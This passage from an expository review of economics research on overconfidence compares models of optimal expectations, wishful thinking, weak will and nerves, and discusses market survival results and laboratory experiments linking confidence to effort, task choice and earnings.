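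This is why she may like lotteries. Suppose an asset usually loses a little and very occasionally pays a fortune, so that its average return is negative. Someone who bets against it gains little from optimism, because she can only lower the probability of the fortune from almost zero to zero. Someone who holds it can enjoy believing that the fortune is much more likely than it is. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if the big win is rare enough, and utility has no upper limit, she will buy the asset even though she dislikes risk in other investments. They point out that bets on horses with long odds return less on average than bets on favourites, and that Russia financed most of its national debt in the 1870s with bonds whose payments depended partly on a lottery.

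When everyone has optimal expectations, identical people can take opposite sides of the same bet. In one example, an asset pays 1.2 with probability 0.75 and 0.4 otherwise, so it pays 1 on average. If everyone had accurate beliefs, it would cost 1 and nobody would want to hold it, since it would bring risk without reward. With optimal expectations, the price is 0.986 and people divide into two groups. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the example's utility function, convert each group's position into an equivalent sure gain or loss.

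| Group | Share of people | Believed chance of the good outcome (true chance 0.75) | Position | Worth to them in anticipation | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists about the asset | 78% | 0.82 | Hold 19% of their wealth in it | +0.7% | −0.5% |
| Pessimists about the asset | 22% | 0.38 | Bet 67% of their wealth against it | +9% | −7% |

Each belief gives the same well-being, so nobody has a reason to switch. The pessimists are also optimistic about their own bet. They make a much larger mistake than the others and get much more pleasure from looking forward to the result. Nobody has private information. The average belief, 0.72, is close to the truth, so a survey that reported only the average would miss the distortion. The asset's price is low enough to make its average return about 1.4 percentage points higher than it would be if everyone had accurate beliefs. Brunnermeier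 and Parker connect this with the high returns on US shares, whose daily movements also include occasional large losses.

In the saving model, people with uncertain incomes overestimate their future earnings and treat them as certain, so they save too little early in life. Each year, on average, they earn less than they expected and cut their spending. They put this down to bad luck and don't learn from it, because they don't know that each year's income is independent of the last. The damage depends on their horizon. Someone with a very long horizon spends almost the same as an accurate saver for most of her life and makes the largest cut near the end.

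The model reproduces the survey pattern in which people say they would like their consumption to rise over time, although it stays flat or falls. But impatience and weak willpower could also make people spend early, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that they enjoy their optimism. One would also need to know what they expected to earn.

### Plans that are too hopeful

In the original model, people change their beliefs only when new information arrives. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) drops this requirement to explain the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when earlier tasks overran.

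In their model a person must finish a job over two dates. The job takes one unit of work plus an overrun, whose size she learns only at the end. Work gets more unpleasant the more she does at once, so she wants to spread it out. Suppose the overrun averages 0.5, and she gives a weight of one half to caring about the next date and another half to looking forward to it. If her expectations are accurate, she does 0.75 at the first date and leaves 0.75 on average for the second. If she expects no overrun, she does 0.5 and leaves 1 on average, so her optimism makes the second date harder.

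With these weights, the best belief is that there will be no overrun, both when she plans the job and when she starts it. She should begin to expect one only if the true average is above 1.5, meaning the job takes, on average, more than two and a half times as long as planned. Her optimism is again as extreme as possible because nothing else in the model limits it. The paper attributes the extreme optimism at the planning date to two simplifying assumptions, that the person doesn't care about the past and that distorting a belief has no direct penalty.

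For larger overruns, she becomes more realistic as the work gets closer, because she has already had most of the pleasure of expecting an easy job and will soon face the consequences of doing too little. She may also accept a deadline. If it forces her to do enough work at the first date, she can go on believing that the rest will be easy with little harm, so her optimism may even grow. Under present bias, by contrast, a deadline is useful because she would otherwise put too much weight on today.

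The difference can be tested by paying someone to predict correctly how long a job will take. If she has present bias and accurate beliefs, the payment doesn't change how she spreads the work. In the model of Brunnermeier and colleagues, it makes her more realistic, so she starts earlier. Paying her to finish quickly, in the same model, makes her more optimistic and her plans worse. The results of an experiment in *Why Do We Procrastinate* (2020) ruled out present bias as the only source of procrastination and were consistent with excessive optimism about future demands on people's time.

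The model assumes that the person knows at the start that she will think differently later, even though she will learn nothing new in between. This is hard to accept, because most people who expected to change their minds tomorrow without new evidence would start to doubt what they think today.

### Can such beliefs be seen in people's choices?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Models in which people enjoy their beliefs are hard to reconcile with this method. Ran Spiegler examined the problem in a 2008 chapter. According to an abstract on the blog *why economics is great* (2007), he used models in which belief is "a carrier of utility" to discuss one view of revealed preference. He also considered the view that economists should keep a narrow version of the method and judge models by it. Optimal expectations could be judged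 this way by asking whether they produce consistent choices and explain why people avoid information.

Someone with optimal expectations can change her choice when an option she doesn't want becomes available. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely, and her well-being gives equal weight to the payoff she anticipates and the payoff she gets. She can take a sure 0.2, or a small bet that wins 0.5 if the good outcome occurs and loses 0.5 otherwise. If she is certain of the good outcome, she takes the small bet, looks forward to 0.5 and gets 0 on average. Her average well-being is 0.25, compared with 0.2 from the sure option.

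Now add a large bet that wins 0.6 or loses 1.2. If she were still certain of the good outcome, she would take the large bet, and her well-being would be 0.15, halfway between the 0.6 she looks forward to and her average result, a loss of 0.3. To keep to the small bet, she must believe the chance of winning is no more than 0.875. Even at 0.875, she would look forward to only 0.375, and her well-being would be 0.1875. So she now does best to be realistic and take the sure 0.2. Adding the large bet makes her switch from the small bet to the safe option, although she never takes the large bet.

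Economists usually require choices to be independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option nobody picks shouldn't change which of the others a person picks. If it does, no fixed ranking of the options can explain the person's choices. Brunnermeier and Parker noticed something similar in their saving model. Offering a person fair insurance, which replaces her uncertain income with its average, may change which beliefs are best for her. If her income is only slightly risky, she stays optimistic and refuses. If it's very risky, she does better to be realistic and accept, and she may start life less happy than if nobody had offered her insurance. They treat such effects as results of the theory, and say that an earlier version could explain some observed behaviour, such as regret. These effects also mean that choices reveal less about what people want.

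Optimism can also lead people to seek information too early. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket that pays 1 with a probability of 0.5. The draw has taken place, but the result is in an envelope that she would normally open tomorrow. If she leaves it shut, she can spend today certain that she has won, and her well-being is 0.75, the average of the 1 she anticipates and the ticket's true expected payoff of 0.5. If she opens it now, her expected well-being is only 0.5. But because she is sure the news is good, she sees no reason to wait.

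Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that people in their model can be better off if news comes late, as with birthday presents, but wouldn't choose to delay it, because they take their own beliefs as given. Someone who trusts her beliefs expects information to help her or, at worst, make no difference. So the model can explain why a surprise is pleasant, but not why a patient would refuse a free test because she is afraid of the result. They also cite Eliaz and Spiegler, who showed in 2003 that feelings about the future cause problems for revealed preference when people choose what to find out.

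### Choosing what to know about oneself

In other theories, people can avoid bad news on purpose. Brunnermeier and colleagues point to models by Bernheim and Thomadsen (2005) and Kőszegi (2006), in which people gather or process information partly to make better decisions and partly for the sake of anticipation or self-image. The pleasure of thinking well of oneself, known as ego utility, doesn't require that anything good is about to happen, unlike the pleasure of looking forward to a prize.

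In the earlier example, a person's chance of success at the task is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and learning which it is would raise her average earnings from 0.125 to 0.145. If she also gets pleasure worth 0.05 per occasion from believing that her chance is at least 0.5, she has that pleasure now but would lose it half the time by learning the truth. The expected loss of 0.025 is more than the 0.02 she would gain from better choices, so she prefers not to know.

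Someone less sure of herself wants to learn the truth. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she has the higher figure, her average is 0.4 and she has no pleasure to lose. Learning the truth would raise her earnings by 0.015 and give her a one-in-four chance of the pleasure. So people stop seeking information about themselves once they are satisfied with what they believe. The people in Brocas and Carrillo's model also stop at a convenient moment, but they do it to keep themselves disciplined.

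This person reasons correctly from what she knows, so her errors average to zero, as they did for people who know they forget bad news. Ego utility therefore more easily explains why many people hold an untested good opinion of themselves than why the average person is too optimistic. As with denial, the effect disappears if the pleasure rises in proportion to belief.

### Beliefs that must be plausible

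Caplin and Leahy object that Brunnermeier and Parker divide a person into one part that uses the true probabilities to choose her beliefs and another that acts on those beliefs. This is awkward if she has to form new beliefs repeatedly, because she would have to keep switching between accurate and optimistic beliefs. They mention one reading that avoids the problem, in which parents choose beliefs for their children.

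In Caplin and Leahy's own model, a person chooses beliefs to feel better now, and the restraint comes from the evidence. The further her belief is from what an unbiased expert would think, the harder it is to hold. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily evidence could tell two sets of probabilities apart. In the example task, the belief of someone who tries becomes

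p = ρe^θ/(ρe^θ + 1 − ρ),

where θ measures how easily she can persuade herself. If θ is 0.69, an even chance becomes 0.667, the same as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model with a w of 0.2. But a chance of 0.01 becomes only about 0.02, where equal weights in their model led to certainty. As Caplin and Leahy put it, "wishful thinking is also not magical thinking".

The two theories differ on what happens when stakes rise. If both the prize and the costs double, the best belief in the example stays the same for Brunnermeier and Parker, because the pleasure and the losses double together. For Caplin and Leahy, believing in success now brings a larger gain, and with the same θ an even chance is believed to be 0.8. Brunnermeier and Parker expect beliefs to become more accurate when mistakes do more harm. For Caplin and Leahy, the actual harm from a mistake doesn't affect the choice of belief, because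 their person cares about the future only through how she feels about it today. That assumption removes the divided self, but also the check that made people careful in important decisions.

Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. A person can do a chore now, for a utility of −1, or wait. If she waits, her utility will be −0.5 if she turns out to be free and −2 if she is busy. The two are equally likely, so waiting gives −1.25 on average and she should act now. With a θ of 1, she persuades herself that she has an 82% chance of being free, which makes waiting seem to give −0.77, and she waits. The margin is small, because their formula also subtracts the effort of persuading herself, which leaves waiting worth −0.992 to her, against −1 for acting now. With a θ of 0.9 she would do the chore at once.

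Their model avoids both difficulties with choice. A person forms a separate belief for each option and gives each its own value, so an extra bet can't change how she ranks the other two. She also prefers to hear news late, because uncertainty leaves room for wishful thinking, so she would leave the envelope shut. In a second version of the model, she distorts her reading of each new piece of evidence instead of her final belief. She then follows Bayes' rule from her own point of view, but two people who start with different opinions can see the same evidence and both become more confident in their own opinions.

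*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2013) reports a model and an experiment in which people act as if the outcomes that pay them more were more likely. Later papers include *Twisting the truth*, on the foundations of such behaviour, and *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, on influencing people who think this way.

Caplin and Leahy show that the wishful thinker in their model makes the same consistent choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different tastes, so choices alone don't reveal wishful thinking. A woman who buys a lottery ticket may overestimate her chances, or she may know the odds and like long shots. To tell which, researchers also have to ask her what she thinks her chances are.

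## How the three explanations compare

The table compares weak will in Bénabou and Tirole's model, nerves in Compte and Postlewaite's and the pleasure of anticipation in Brunnermeier and Parker's.

| | Weak will | Nerves | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the belief enters | The choice rule: the person tries only if βp ≥ c | The chance of success, ρ, which rises with the remembered success rate | Well-being, which includes the expected payoff |
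| Is the false belief itself useful? | Yes, it gets worthwhile tasks done | The rosy memory is useful, but the forecast based on it isn't | Yes, as a pleasure, though it makes choices worse |
| Does the person know of the bias? | Yes, at least in part | No, or underestimates it | No |
| Does it last once ability is well known? | No, if the person fully allows for forgetting | Yes, because the record itself is biased | It can, if the person blames each disappointment on bad luck |
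| What would make it pointless? | A strong will, or a way to bind oneself | Steady nerves | Caring only about results, or having no wait for them |

Compte and Postlewaite think that in Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can manage their confidence only temporarily. If someone allows for her own forgetting and has a precise estimate of her ability, that estimate is almost certainly correct. But Bénabou and Tirole stress that people never finish learning about themselves, because their abilities change with age, their goals shift over a career, and their circumstances vary. A surgeon may know her success rate at one operation and still have little idea how well she would run a department.

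Overconfidence can also last without helping anyone. Compte and Postlewaite discuss a model by Rabin and Schrag in which people form a first impression and then, without noticing, misread later evidence as support for it. On average, they remain too sure of the view they favour.

Whether people know about their bias and how long it lasts depend on how they came to hold the belief as well as on why it helps them. Bénabou and Tirole say that their account of selective memory would work equally well for people who enjoy thinking well of themselves. The unnoticed bias in Compte and Postlewaite's model would also help a weak-willed person. So finding that people were unaware of their overconfidence wouldn't show which benefit it brought.

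### Offsetting one fault with another

Overconfidence helps a weak-willed person because it encourages her to make an effort, which offsets her impatience. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, connects such cases with the theory of the second best, which Lipsey and Lancaster set out in 1956. They argued that if people can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others won't necessarily make them better off.

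Compte and Postlewaite reduce the weak-willed case to a single change in the choice rule. Performance no longer depends on confidence, and the person acts only if p is greater than c/β. The most costly task she accepts has a cost of βp and succeeds with probability ρ, so a slightly higher belief adds tasks worth ρ − βp each. If her belief is accurate, each is worth (1 − β)ρ, which is positive whenever β is below 1. With a β of 0.8 and a true chance of success of 0.5, the next task is worth 0.1. If she takes her memory at face value, she could reach the ideal belief, 0.625, by dismissing 40% of her failures. A small bias can help even if costs aren't evenly spread, as long as she wrongly turns down some tasks.

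The rule leaves open why the person demands so much of a task before attempting it. She might dread effort, or fear looking foolish, out of proportion to the harm either would do her. A high opinion of her chances would then help in the same way, even without present bias.

The lawyer's rosy memory makes up for his nerves, but it also leads him to take bad cases, which only harms him. The person in Brunnermeier and Parker's model has no fault to correct. Both choose badly only because they must act on the same belief that helps them.

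Waldman's *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* (1994) offers a reason why people might have two offsetting faults instead of none. As Compte and Postlewaite describe his model, people inherit whether they dislike effort and whether they judge their ability correctly or overrate it. Someone with neither fault has the most offspring. But someone who dislikes effort has more offspring if she is also overconfident, because she then works harder.

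The version of the example task where people choose their effort e, at a cost of e²/2, can illustrate this. Suppose earnings measure the number of offspring, the true chance is 0.5, an overconfident person believes it is 0.6, and a person who dislikes effort feels its cost as 25% higher than it is.

| | Believes 0.5 | Believes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Feels effort at its true cost | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Feels effort as 25% more costly | 0.12 | 0.1248 |

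In a population where everyone has both faults, anyone who loses only one drops from 0.1248 to 0.12. Someone who loses both does slightly better than the rest, but her partner will usually have both faults. If each trait comes from either parent at random, half of their children will inherit only one fault and do worse. Sexual inheritance can therefore preserve a combination that isn't the best.

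The same reasoning applies to a population with neither fault, since losing accuracy or gaining a dislike of effort also lowers the score to 0.12. Waldman's argument therefore explains how the two faults could persist together, but whether a population has both or neither may depend on where it started. His argument supplies the kind of evolutionary process that Compte and Postlewaite left out of their model, but for people whose choice rule is wrong, not for people with bad nerves.

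### Commitment and better rewards

In the example task, a weak-willed person with an accurate belief would earn 0.125 if she could bind herself to her plans. If her β were 0.8, raising the reward for success by a quarter would have the same effect, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and she would then try every task worth trying at the original reward. After either change, the belief of 0.625 that used to help her would make her try too much, and she would earn only 0.117, not counting the extra reward.

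Being able to commit to working may bring a second gain, because it would remove her temptation to tamper with her memory. Bénabou and Tirole point out that she can't commit not to tamper either, and that the tampering may hurt her more than her weak will does. In the earlier example with bad news and a β of 0.7, she would average 0.125 if she faced the truth and kept to her plans. Weak will lowers this to 0.114, and denial lowers it further to 0.096.

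The lawyer already takes every case he thinks is worthwhile, and a contract obliging him to take more wouldn't improve his performance. A larger fee might even worsen it. Compte and Postlewaite observe that fear interferes with performance exactly when performance matters, as when a golfer faces a putt to win. Their equations leave out this effect, since the lawyer's confidence depends only on the record he remembers.

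Commitment devices would reduce overconfidence if people need it to motivate themselves. They could increase it if people enjoy anticipation, because commitment makes optimism less harmful, as the deadline did in the planning model.

### Why correcting one bias can do harm

Besharov imagines a friend who keeps overestimating how well he will do in exams and business ventures. Teaching him to be less optimistic may make him worse off if he has other biases too. In Besharov's model, a person chooses how much effort to make today for a benefit soon afterwards. He overestimates what effort achieves, gives too much weight to the present, and feels regret or self-satisfaction about how hard he has worked.

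If the friend faces the example task with a β of 0.8 and a belief of 0.625, the two biases cancel exactly and he earns 0.125. Correcting only his confidence lowers this to 0.12, and correcting only his weak will lowers it to 0.117. But if his belief were 0.9, he would earn only 0.101, and correcting his confidence alone would raise this to 0.12. You would therefore need to know how large both biases are to decide whether to intervene.

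Correcting every bias you know about can still leave someone worse off if you miss another. Suppose the friend believes 0.6, has a β of 0.8, and also takes pride in hard work, which makes effort feel 20% less costly than it is. His pride and weak will cancel out, so he tries tasks that cost up to 0.6 and earns 0.12. If you correct his overconfidence and weak will but miss his pride, he tries tasks that cost up to 0.625 and earns only 0.117.

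Besharov uses the interaction between biases to explain why people don't correct their own. They may not know how their biases interact, or the biases may already produce the right amount of effort. In the second case, a researcher who could measure each bias but didn't know how much effort was right would wrongly conclude that the person needed help. If correction takes effort, it can also make sense to correct only part of the error.

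Whether overconfidence pays depends on what counts as being better off. Besharov judges welfare by what an unbiased person would choose. He thinks this standard is easiest to defend for overconfidence, because an overconfident person is wrong about what his effort will achieve. It is harder to defend for present bias, since it seems arbitrary to say that the earlier self knows best, and hardest for regret, which is painful in itself. By the same standard, the pleasure of anticipation, which is central to Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, would not count.

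### Predictions that separate the models

**Ability in place of effort.** When an able student can pass without studying, she does best to be pessimistic if her will is weak. With a β of 0.8 and a true chance of 0.5, her ideal belief was 0.375. A student who enjoys anticipation should be as optimistic here as in the original task. Suppose that studying guarantees a pass, its cost is uniformly distributed, and both the studying and the result come tomorrow. If p rises slightly, the exam looks easier on the share p of occasions when she won't study, so anticipation grows at the rate wp. She also skips some studying that would have been worth p − ρ, so her real payoff falls at the rate (1 − w)(p − ρ). Both rates are the same as in the original task, so with a w of 0.2 her best belief is again 0.667. Compte and Postlewaite's argument also supports some optimism, because confidence would calm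 a nervous student whether or not ability replaces study.

The result would be less clear if people could enjoy their beliefs in any way. Bénabou and Tirole complain that psychology offers little guidance on what form this pleasure takes. Depending on the form, people might avoid information about themselves, seek it, or prefer low expectations, so a theory that allows any form can fit almost any result. Brunnermeier and Parker's version is easier to test because the pleasure comes only from the payoffs people expect.

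The effect of higher stakes depends on whether only the prize rises or the costs rise too. If only the prize rises, weak will stops mattering once the prize is large enough. With a prize of 2.5 instead of 1, a person with accurate beliefs, a β of 0.8 and a true chance of 0.5 tries every task, so more confidence changes nothing. If the prize and the costs both double, the ideal belief stays the same, but forgetting bad news brings twice the gain. If forgetting takes no more mental effort than before, we should expect people to deceive themselves more.

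Brunnermeier and Parker argue that people become more accurate when their mistakes do more harm. They cite evidence that people state more optimistic probabilities when nothing depends on them, and that weather forecasters and professional oddsmakers predict very accurately. Doubling both the prize and the costs in the example task wouldn't test this view, because the best belief would stay the same. An experimenter would have to make errors more harmful without making the prize more attractive, for example by offering more tasks that cost slightly more than 0.5, so that an overconfident person makes more mistakes for the same prize.

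If clear records made the lawyer count every verdict, he would lose the memory that calms him, win fewer of the cases he took and earn less. Clear records might help a weak-willed person in denial, because they make bad news harder to forget. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, they need not change anything, because savers know exactly what they earned last year and still expect to earn more next year.

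Of the three, only the weak-willed person has a reason to refuse a free and accurate test of her ability, and only if she is already confident enough to work. The lawyer expects the test to confirm his memory, and the optimist expects good news. People who value a good opinion of themselves for its own sake may also refuse the test, and they would still refuse it if they could commit themselves in advance. The weak-willed person should accept it in that case, because bad news could no longer put her off worthwhile tasks.

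### Survival among accurate people

If people with accurate beliefs do better, they might eventually displace the overconfident ones. This is less of a problem for the willpower and performance explanations, because the right amount of overconfidence lets people earn more than accurate people with the same weakness. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the optimist earns less than an accurate person, and her benefit is the pleasure of anticipation.

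Brunnermeier and Parker give several reasons why such people might survive. They make smaller errors when mistakes would hurt them more, so they are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias. Many economic environments also favour people who take more risk. Happiness is also linked to better health, which could matter over a longer period.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that a market can drive out traders with wrong beliefs. In each round of their model, one of several outcomes occurs, with the same probabilities every time. For each outcome, traders can buy a security that pays 1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call such a market complete because traders can insure against, or bet on, every outcome.

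Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes and two equally patient traders. One correctly believes that the first outcome has a probability of 0.5, and the other, an optimist, believes it is 0.6. If their utility is the logarithm of consumption, each invests the same share of her wealth every round and divides it between the securities in proportion to her beliefs. When the first outcome occurs, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When the second occurs, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After one of each, the ratio has fallen by 4%, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. In the long run, it halves about every 34 rounds.

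In general, a trader's fate depends on a survival index:

ln δ − D,

where δ is her ordinary discount factor, which measures patience, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her beliefs from the true probabilities. If anyone else has a higher index, her consumption shrinks towards zero. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter as long as she is averse to it and badly wants to avoid consuming nothing, so in these markets Brunnermeier and Parker can't rely on the argument that risk-takers gain.

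For the optimist who believes 0.6, D is about 0.02. She can make up for this with patience. If the accurate trader's δ is 0.95, an optimist with a δ above about 0.97 will survive and the accurate trader will vanish. Small errors reduce relative wealth slowly, because D grows roughly with the square of the error. A trader who believed 0.51 would take about 3,500 rounds to lose half of her relative wealth.

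In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, two people can be equally happy but have very different prospects in this market. In their asset example, one group put the chance of the good outcome at 0.82 and the other at 0.38, when the true chance was 0.75. If they held these beliefs permanently and had logarithmic utility, the first group would typically lose about 1.5% a round relative to an accurate trader and the second about 25%. If all traders are equally patient, wealth eventually goes to those whose beliefs are closest to the truth. Without any accurate traders, the first group would therefore end up with almost all the wealth, and prices would reflect its mistaken belief.

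Blume and Easley's result covers traders who don't learn. It requires that traders can bet on every outcome, that total resources don't grow too quickly, and that everyone gives some probability to every possible outcome, since a trader who ruled one out would lose everything when it occurred. Brunnermeier and Parker allow people to rule out possible outcomes, although their investors never go far enough to risk losing everything.

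The theory is less settled when traders learn. In *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Massari (2013) gave a counterexample to a theorem from another paper by Blume and Easley. The theorem is about when traders who learn and differ in patience vanish from complete markets.

The market result also concerns outcomes that traders can't influence. The lawyer who believes he wins 75% of his cases would lose money by betting on them against people who knew he wins 52.5%. But he earns his living by arguing cases, and his confidence helps him win them.

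## Does confidence raise effort and performance?

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, confidence helps a weak-willed person only if it makes her work harder. In Compte and Postlewaite's, it has to make a lawyer better at his job without extra work. Brunnermeier and Parker's model requires neither effect, but it predicts that optimists will accept tasks they should refuse. The same belief can affect effort, performance and choice of tasks at once. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2022) points out that workers' beliefs about their skill affect which pay scheme they prefer, how hard they work and which career they enter.

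Comparing confident people with less confident ones gives only weak evidence that confidence raises performance, because people who do well have good reason to be confident. Researchers therefore have to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They have done this by correcting mistaken beliefs, adding random errors to test scores, and giving some people an easier test than others.

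### Working longer

Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, asked 180 people in Bonn to drag sliders to the midpoint of a scale. There were 20 screens with 11 sliders each, and each correctly placed slider earned 5 cents. The computer didn't display a slider's exact position, so people had to judge it by eye. Afterwards, participants distributed 100 balls among eleven ranges of scores to show how likely they thought each range was.

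On average, participants had placed about 39 of the 220 sliders correctly, or 18%, but thought they had placed about 108, or 49%. Because one score is a noisy measure of skill, Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch counted someone as overconfident only if the median of her belief was above the range in which her true skill probably lay. For example, a person with 39 correct sliders had to believe she had more than about 50. Even so, 166 of the 176 people in the analysis were overconfident and only 5 were underconfident.

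Half of them then learned their real scores. Everyone could do up to 20 more screens at the same rate of pay and could leave the laboratory at any point. Overconfident people who had learned their scores lowered their opinion of themselves and did less work than overconfident people who hadn't. In the published version of the study, Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch also report that bad news about ability reduces effort.

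The result could have gone the other way. Some people work until they have earned a set amount, as taxi drivers seem to do when they go home after reaching a daily target, and for them confidence reduces effort. Someone who wanted to earn one euro and thought she got half the sliders right would expect to need four screens. If she learned that she got 18% right, she would expect to need eleven. The slider experiment suggests that most people instead work more when they are more confident, as Bénabou and Tirole assume.

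Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch also found that among people who didn't learn their scores, a belief 10 percentage points higher went with about 2.6 more screens. This is weaker evidence, because they measured the belief after the work. People may have continued because they thought they were doing well, or they may have decided they were good at the task because they had stuck with it. The comparison between informed and uninformed people avoids this problem, but almost everyone who got news got bad news, so the experiment can't show whether good news raises effort. It also can't show how much of the drop came from disappointment instead of a lower expected return.

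The experiment also doesn't show that the extra work was good for anyone. The average person expected to earn 27 cents a screen and actually earned about 10. If she found the work worth doing for 20 cents but not for 10, she was better off stopping. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, extra effort helps a person only if she would otherwise do less than she wanted to, and the experiment didn't measure that. People were paid the same day, so present bias had little chance to reduce their effort.

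But an overconfident worker can be good for her colleagues. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) ran a laboratory experiment in which teammates' efforts reinforced each other. They used easy or hard general knowledge quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence. Overconfidence led to more effort, less free riding and higher team revenue, mainly because the overconfident person herself worked harder.

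Suppose two teammates each face the example task and split everything they earn. Each bears the full cost of her own attempt but keeps only half of what a success earns, so if she correctly believes her chance of success is 0.5, she tries the task only when it costs at most 0.25. The next table shows what happens if one or both of them become certain of success.

| Who is certain of success | Earnings of the first teammate | Earnings of the second teammate |
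|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Only the first | 0.063 | 0.156 |
| Both | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Overconfidence is again a second-best remedy, but here it offsets the incentive to leave the work to someone else. It hurts the person who has it unless her teammate has it too. The experiment therefore supports the link from confidence to effort, but the benefit to the team depends on having other people to share with.

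### Confidence in what one already knows

Bénabou and Tirole expect confidence to reduce effort when an able person needs less effort to succeed. Fischer and Sliwka (2018), in *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, tested whether the effect of confidence depends on what a person is confident about. They recruited 645 students in Cologne and had usable data from 615.

The students took two tests. One tested their knowledge by asking them to rank cities by population, three at a time. The other tested their memory by giving them 15 minutes to memorise made-up codes for 36 cities. For each test, they then received a score that they knew was their true result plus a random number between −2 and +2. Two students with the same result could therefore rate themselves differently by chance. Each extra point added at random raised a student's estimate of her rank by about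 8 percentile points for memory and 6 for knowledge.

The students then took a final test on city populations, with a prize of 10 euros for anyone who beat half of her group. Beforehand, they could spend up to 3 euros on information about the cities in the test, at 50 cents per package of ten, and had 15 minutes to study it. They spent 1.36 euros on average.

Confidence in one's memory should always encourage studying, because it makes each hour of study seem more productive. Confidence in one's knowledge should have mixed effects, because the prize depends on passing a threshold. If a student already expects to pass comfortably, more confidence should make her study less, as with Bénabou and Tirole's pass-fail rewards. But a student who thinks she is far below the threshold sees little point in learning a few more cities, so she should study more if she comes to believe she is close to it.

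The table shows the estimated effect of raising a student's confidence by 10 percentile points, using only the changes in confidence that came from luck. It separates students who did better on the first knowledge test from those who did worse.

| | Better half: spending | Better half: final rank | Worse half: spending | Worse half: final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confidence in memory | +9 cents | No reliable change | +12 cents | +3 percentile points |
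| More confidence in knowledge | −9 cents | −3 percentile points | +15 cents | +5 percentile points |

The results match the predictions, though the evidence that confidence in their knowledge harmed the better half is only marginally significant. Fischer and Sliwka also added eight sessions to their original sixteen to gain statistical power, which is a reason for caution about borderline results. The effects are modest. Across all students, a 10-point increase in confidence in memory raised spending by about 8 cents, or 6% of the average.

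This is good evidence that people's effort follows the return they expect from it, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory requires. It also supports their distinction between tasks where confidence motivates people and tasks where it leads them to try less. But the students' confidence was about their rank, and they weren't very overconfident. After hearing their scores, they overestimated their position by about one place in the memory test and one and a half in the knowledge test. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how beliefs affect effort than of what large errors do.

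Studies of feedback that Fischer and Sliwka review show the same kind of complacency. In a university experiment, Azmat and colleagues repeatedly told some students how their grades compared with others'. These students did worse for the first six months, which Azmat and colleagues attribute to students having underrated themselves and relaxing when they learned they were doing well. In a laboratory study by Kuhnen and Tymula, people who ranked higher than they expected produced less afterwards, and people who ranked lower than they expected produced more. In both studies, people may have cared about rank for its own sake, so those already ahead had less to work for.

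### Choosing the wrong work

All three models assume that people decide what to attempt by comparing their believed chance of success with the cost. In *Confidence and Career Choices*, Barron and Gravert (2022) tested this assumption with a laboratory version of choosing a job. One hundred participants had four minutes to solve twelve picture puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Half received a slightly easier set, with four puzzles changed. Each person competed only with the nine others who had the same set, so the easier puzzles didn't change anyone's chance of being in the top half of their group.

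The easier puzzles made people more confident of being in the top half. Those who got them put their chance at 84% on average, against 63% for the others, although the true average was 50% in both groups. Moore and Healy describe this kind of overplacement on easy tasks, but in this experiment it affected pay exactly as overestimating the chance of success would have.

Participants then moved sliders for ten rounds of two minutes. From the second round on, they could choose between a fixed rate and a gamble that paid 1 euro for every 20 sliders if they had been in the top half on the puzzles and nothing otherwise. The fixed rate rose from 15 cents to 80 cents over the rounds. This choice is nearly the same as the one in the example task. Taking the gamble costs a person the fixed rate, so she should take it only if her chance of being in the top half is at least as large as that rate in euros.

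People with the easier puzzles chose the gamble in 68% of rounds, compared with 50% for the others. *Beliefs and actions* (Barron and Gravert, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports the consequences for earnings.

| | Harder puzzles (less confident) | Easier puzzles (more confident) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the bottom half | €3.47 | €2.11 |
| Earnings in the top half | €11.07 | €11.27 |
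| Earnings of everyone | €7.27 | €6.69 |

The bottom half lost about 40% of their earnings. The top half gained almost nothing, because most of them were already confident enough to gamble. The fall in the overall average isn't statistically reliable in a sample of this size. If the top half had started out doubting themselves, greater confidence could have helped them as much as it hurt the others. Barron and Gravert calculate that switching from the fixed rate to the gamble in every round would cost someone in the bottom half about €5.40 and earn someone in the top half about €5.80 more.

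This result confirms the harm that overconfidence does in Compte and Postlewaite's model, where the lawyer takes cases he should refuse. The experiment couldn't have shown the benefit, because people chose how to be paid after they had finished the puzzles, when confidence could no longer improve their chance of being in the top half.

Barron and Gravert also found that confidence had no effect on effort. Both groups completed about 12 sliders a minute. In the first round, where everyone had to take the gamble, even people who thought they had no chance worked about as fast as those who were certain. This differs from the Bonn result, perhaps because participants were already working about as fast as they could. The fixed rate rose more than fivefold during the session, and that didn't make them work faster either. They also had to stay for all ten rounds, whereas in Bonn people could decide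 how long to work. Confidence may affect how long people are willing to continue even when it doesn't affect their speed, so this result is weak evidence against Bénabou and Tirole.

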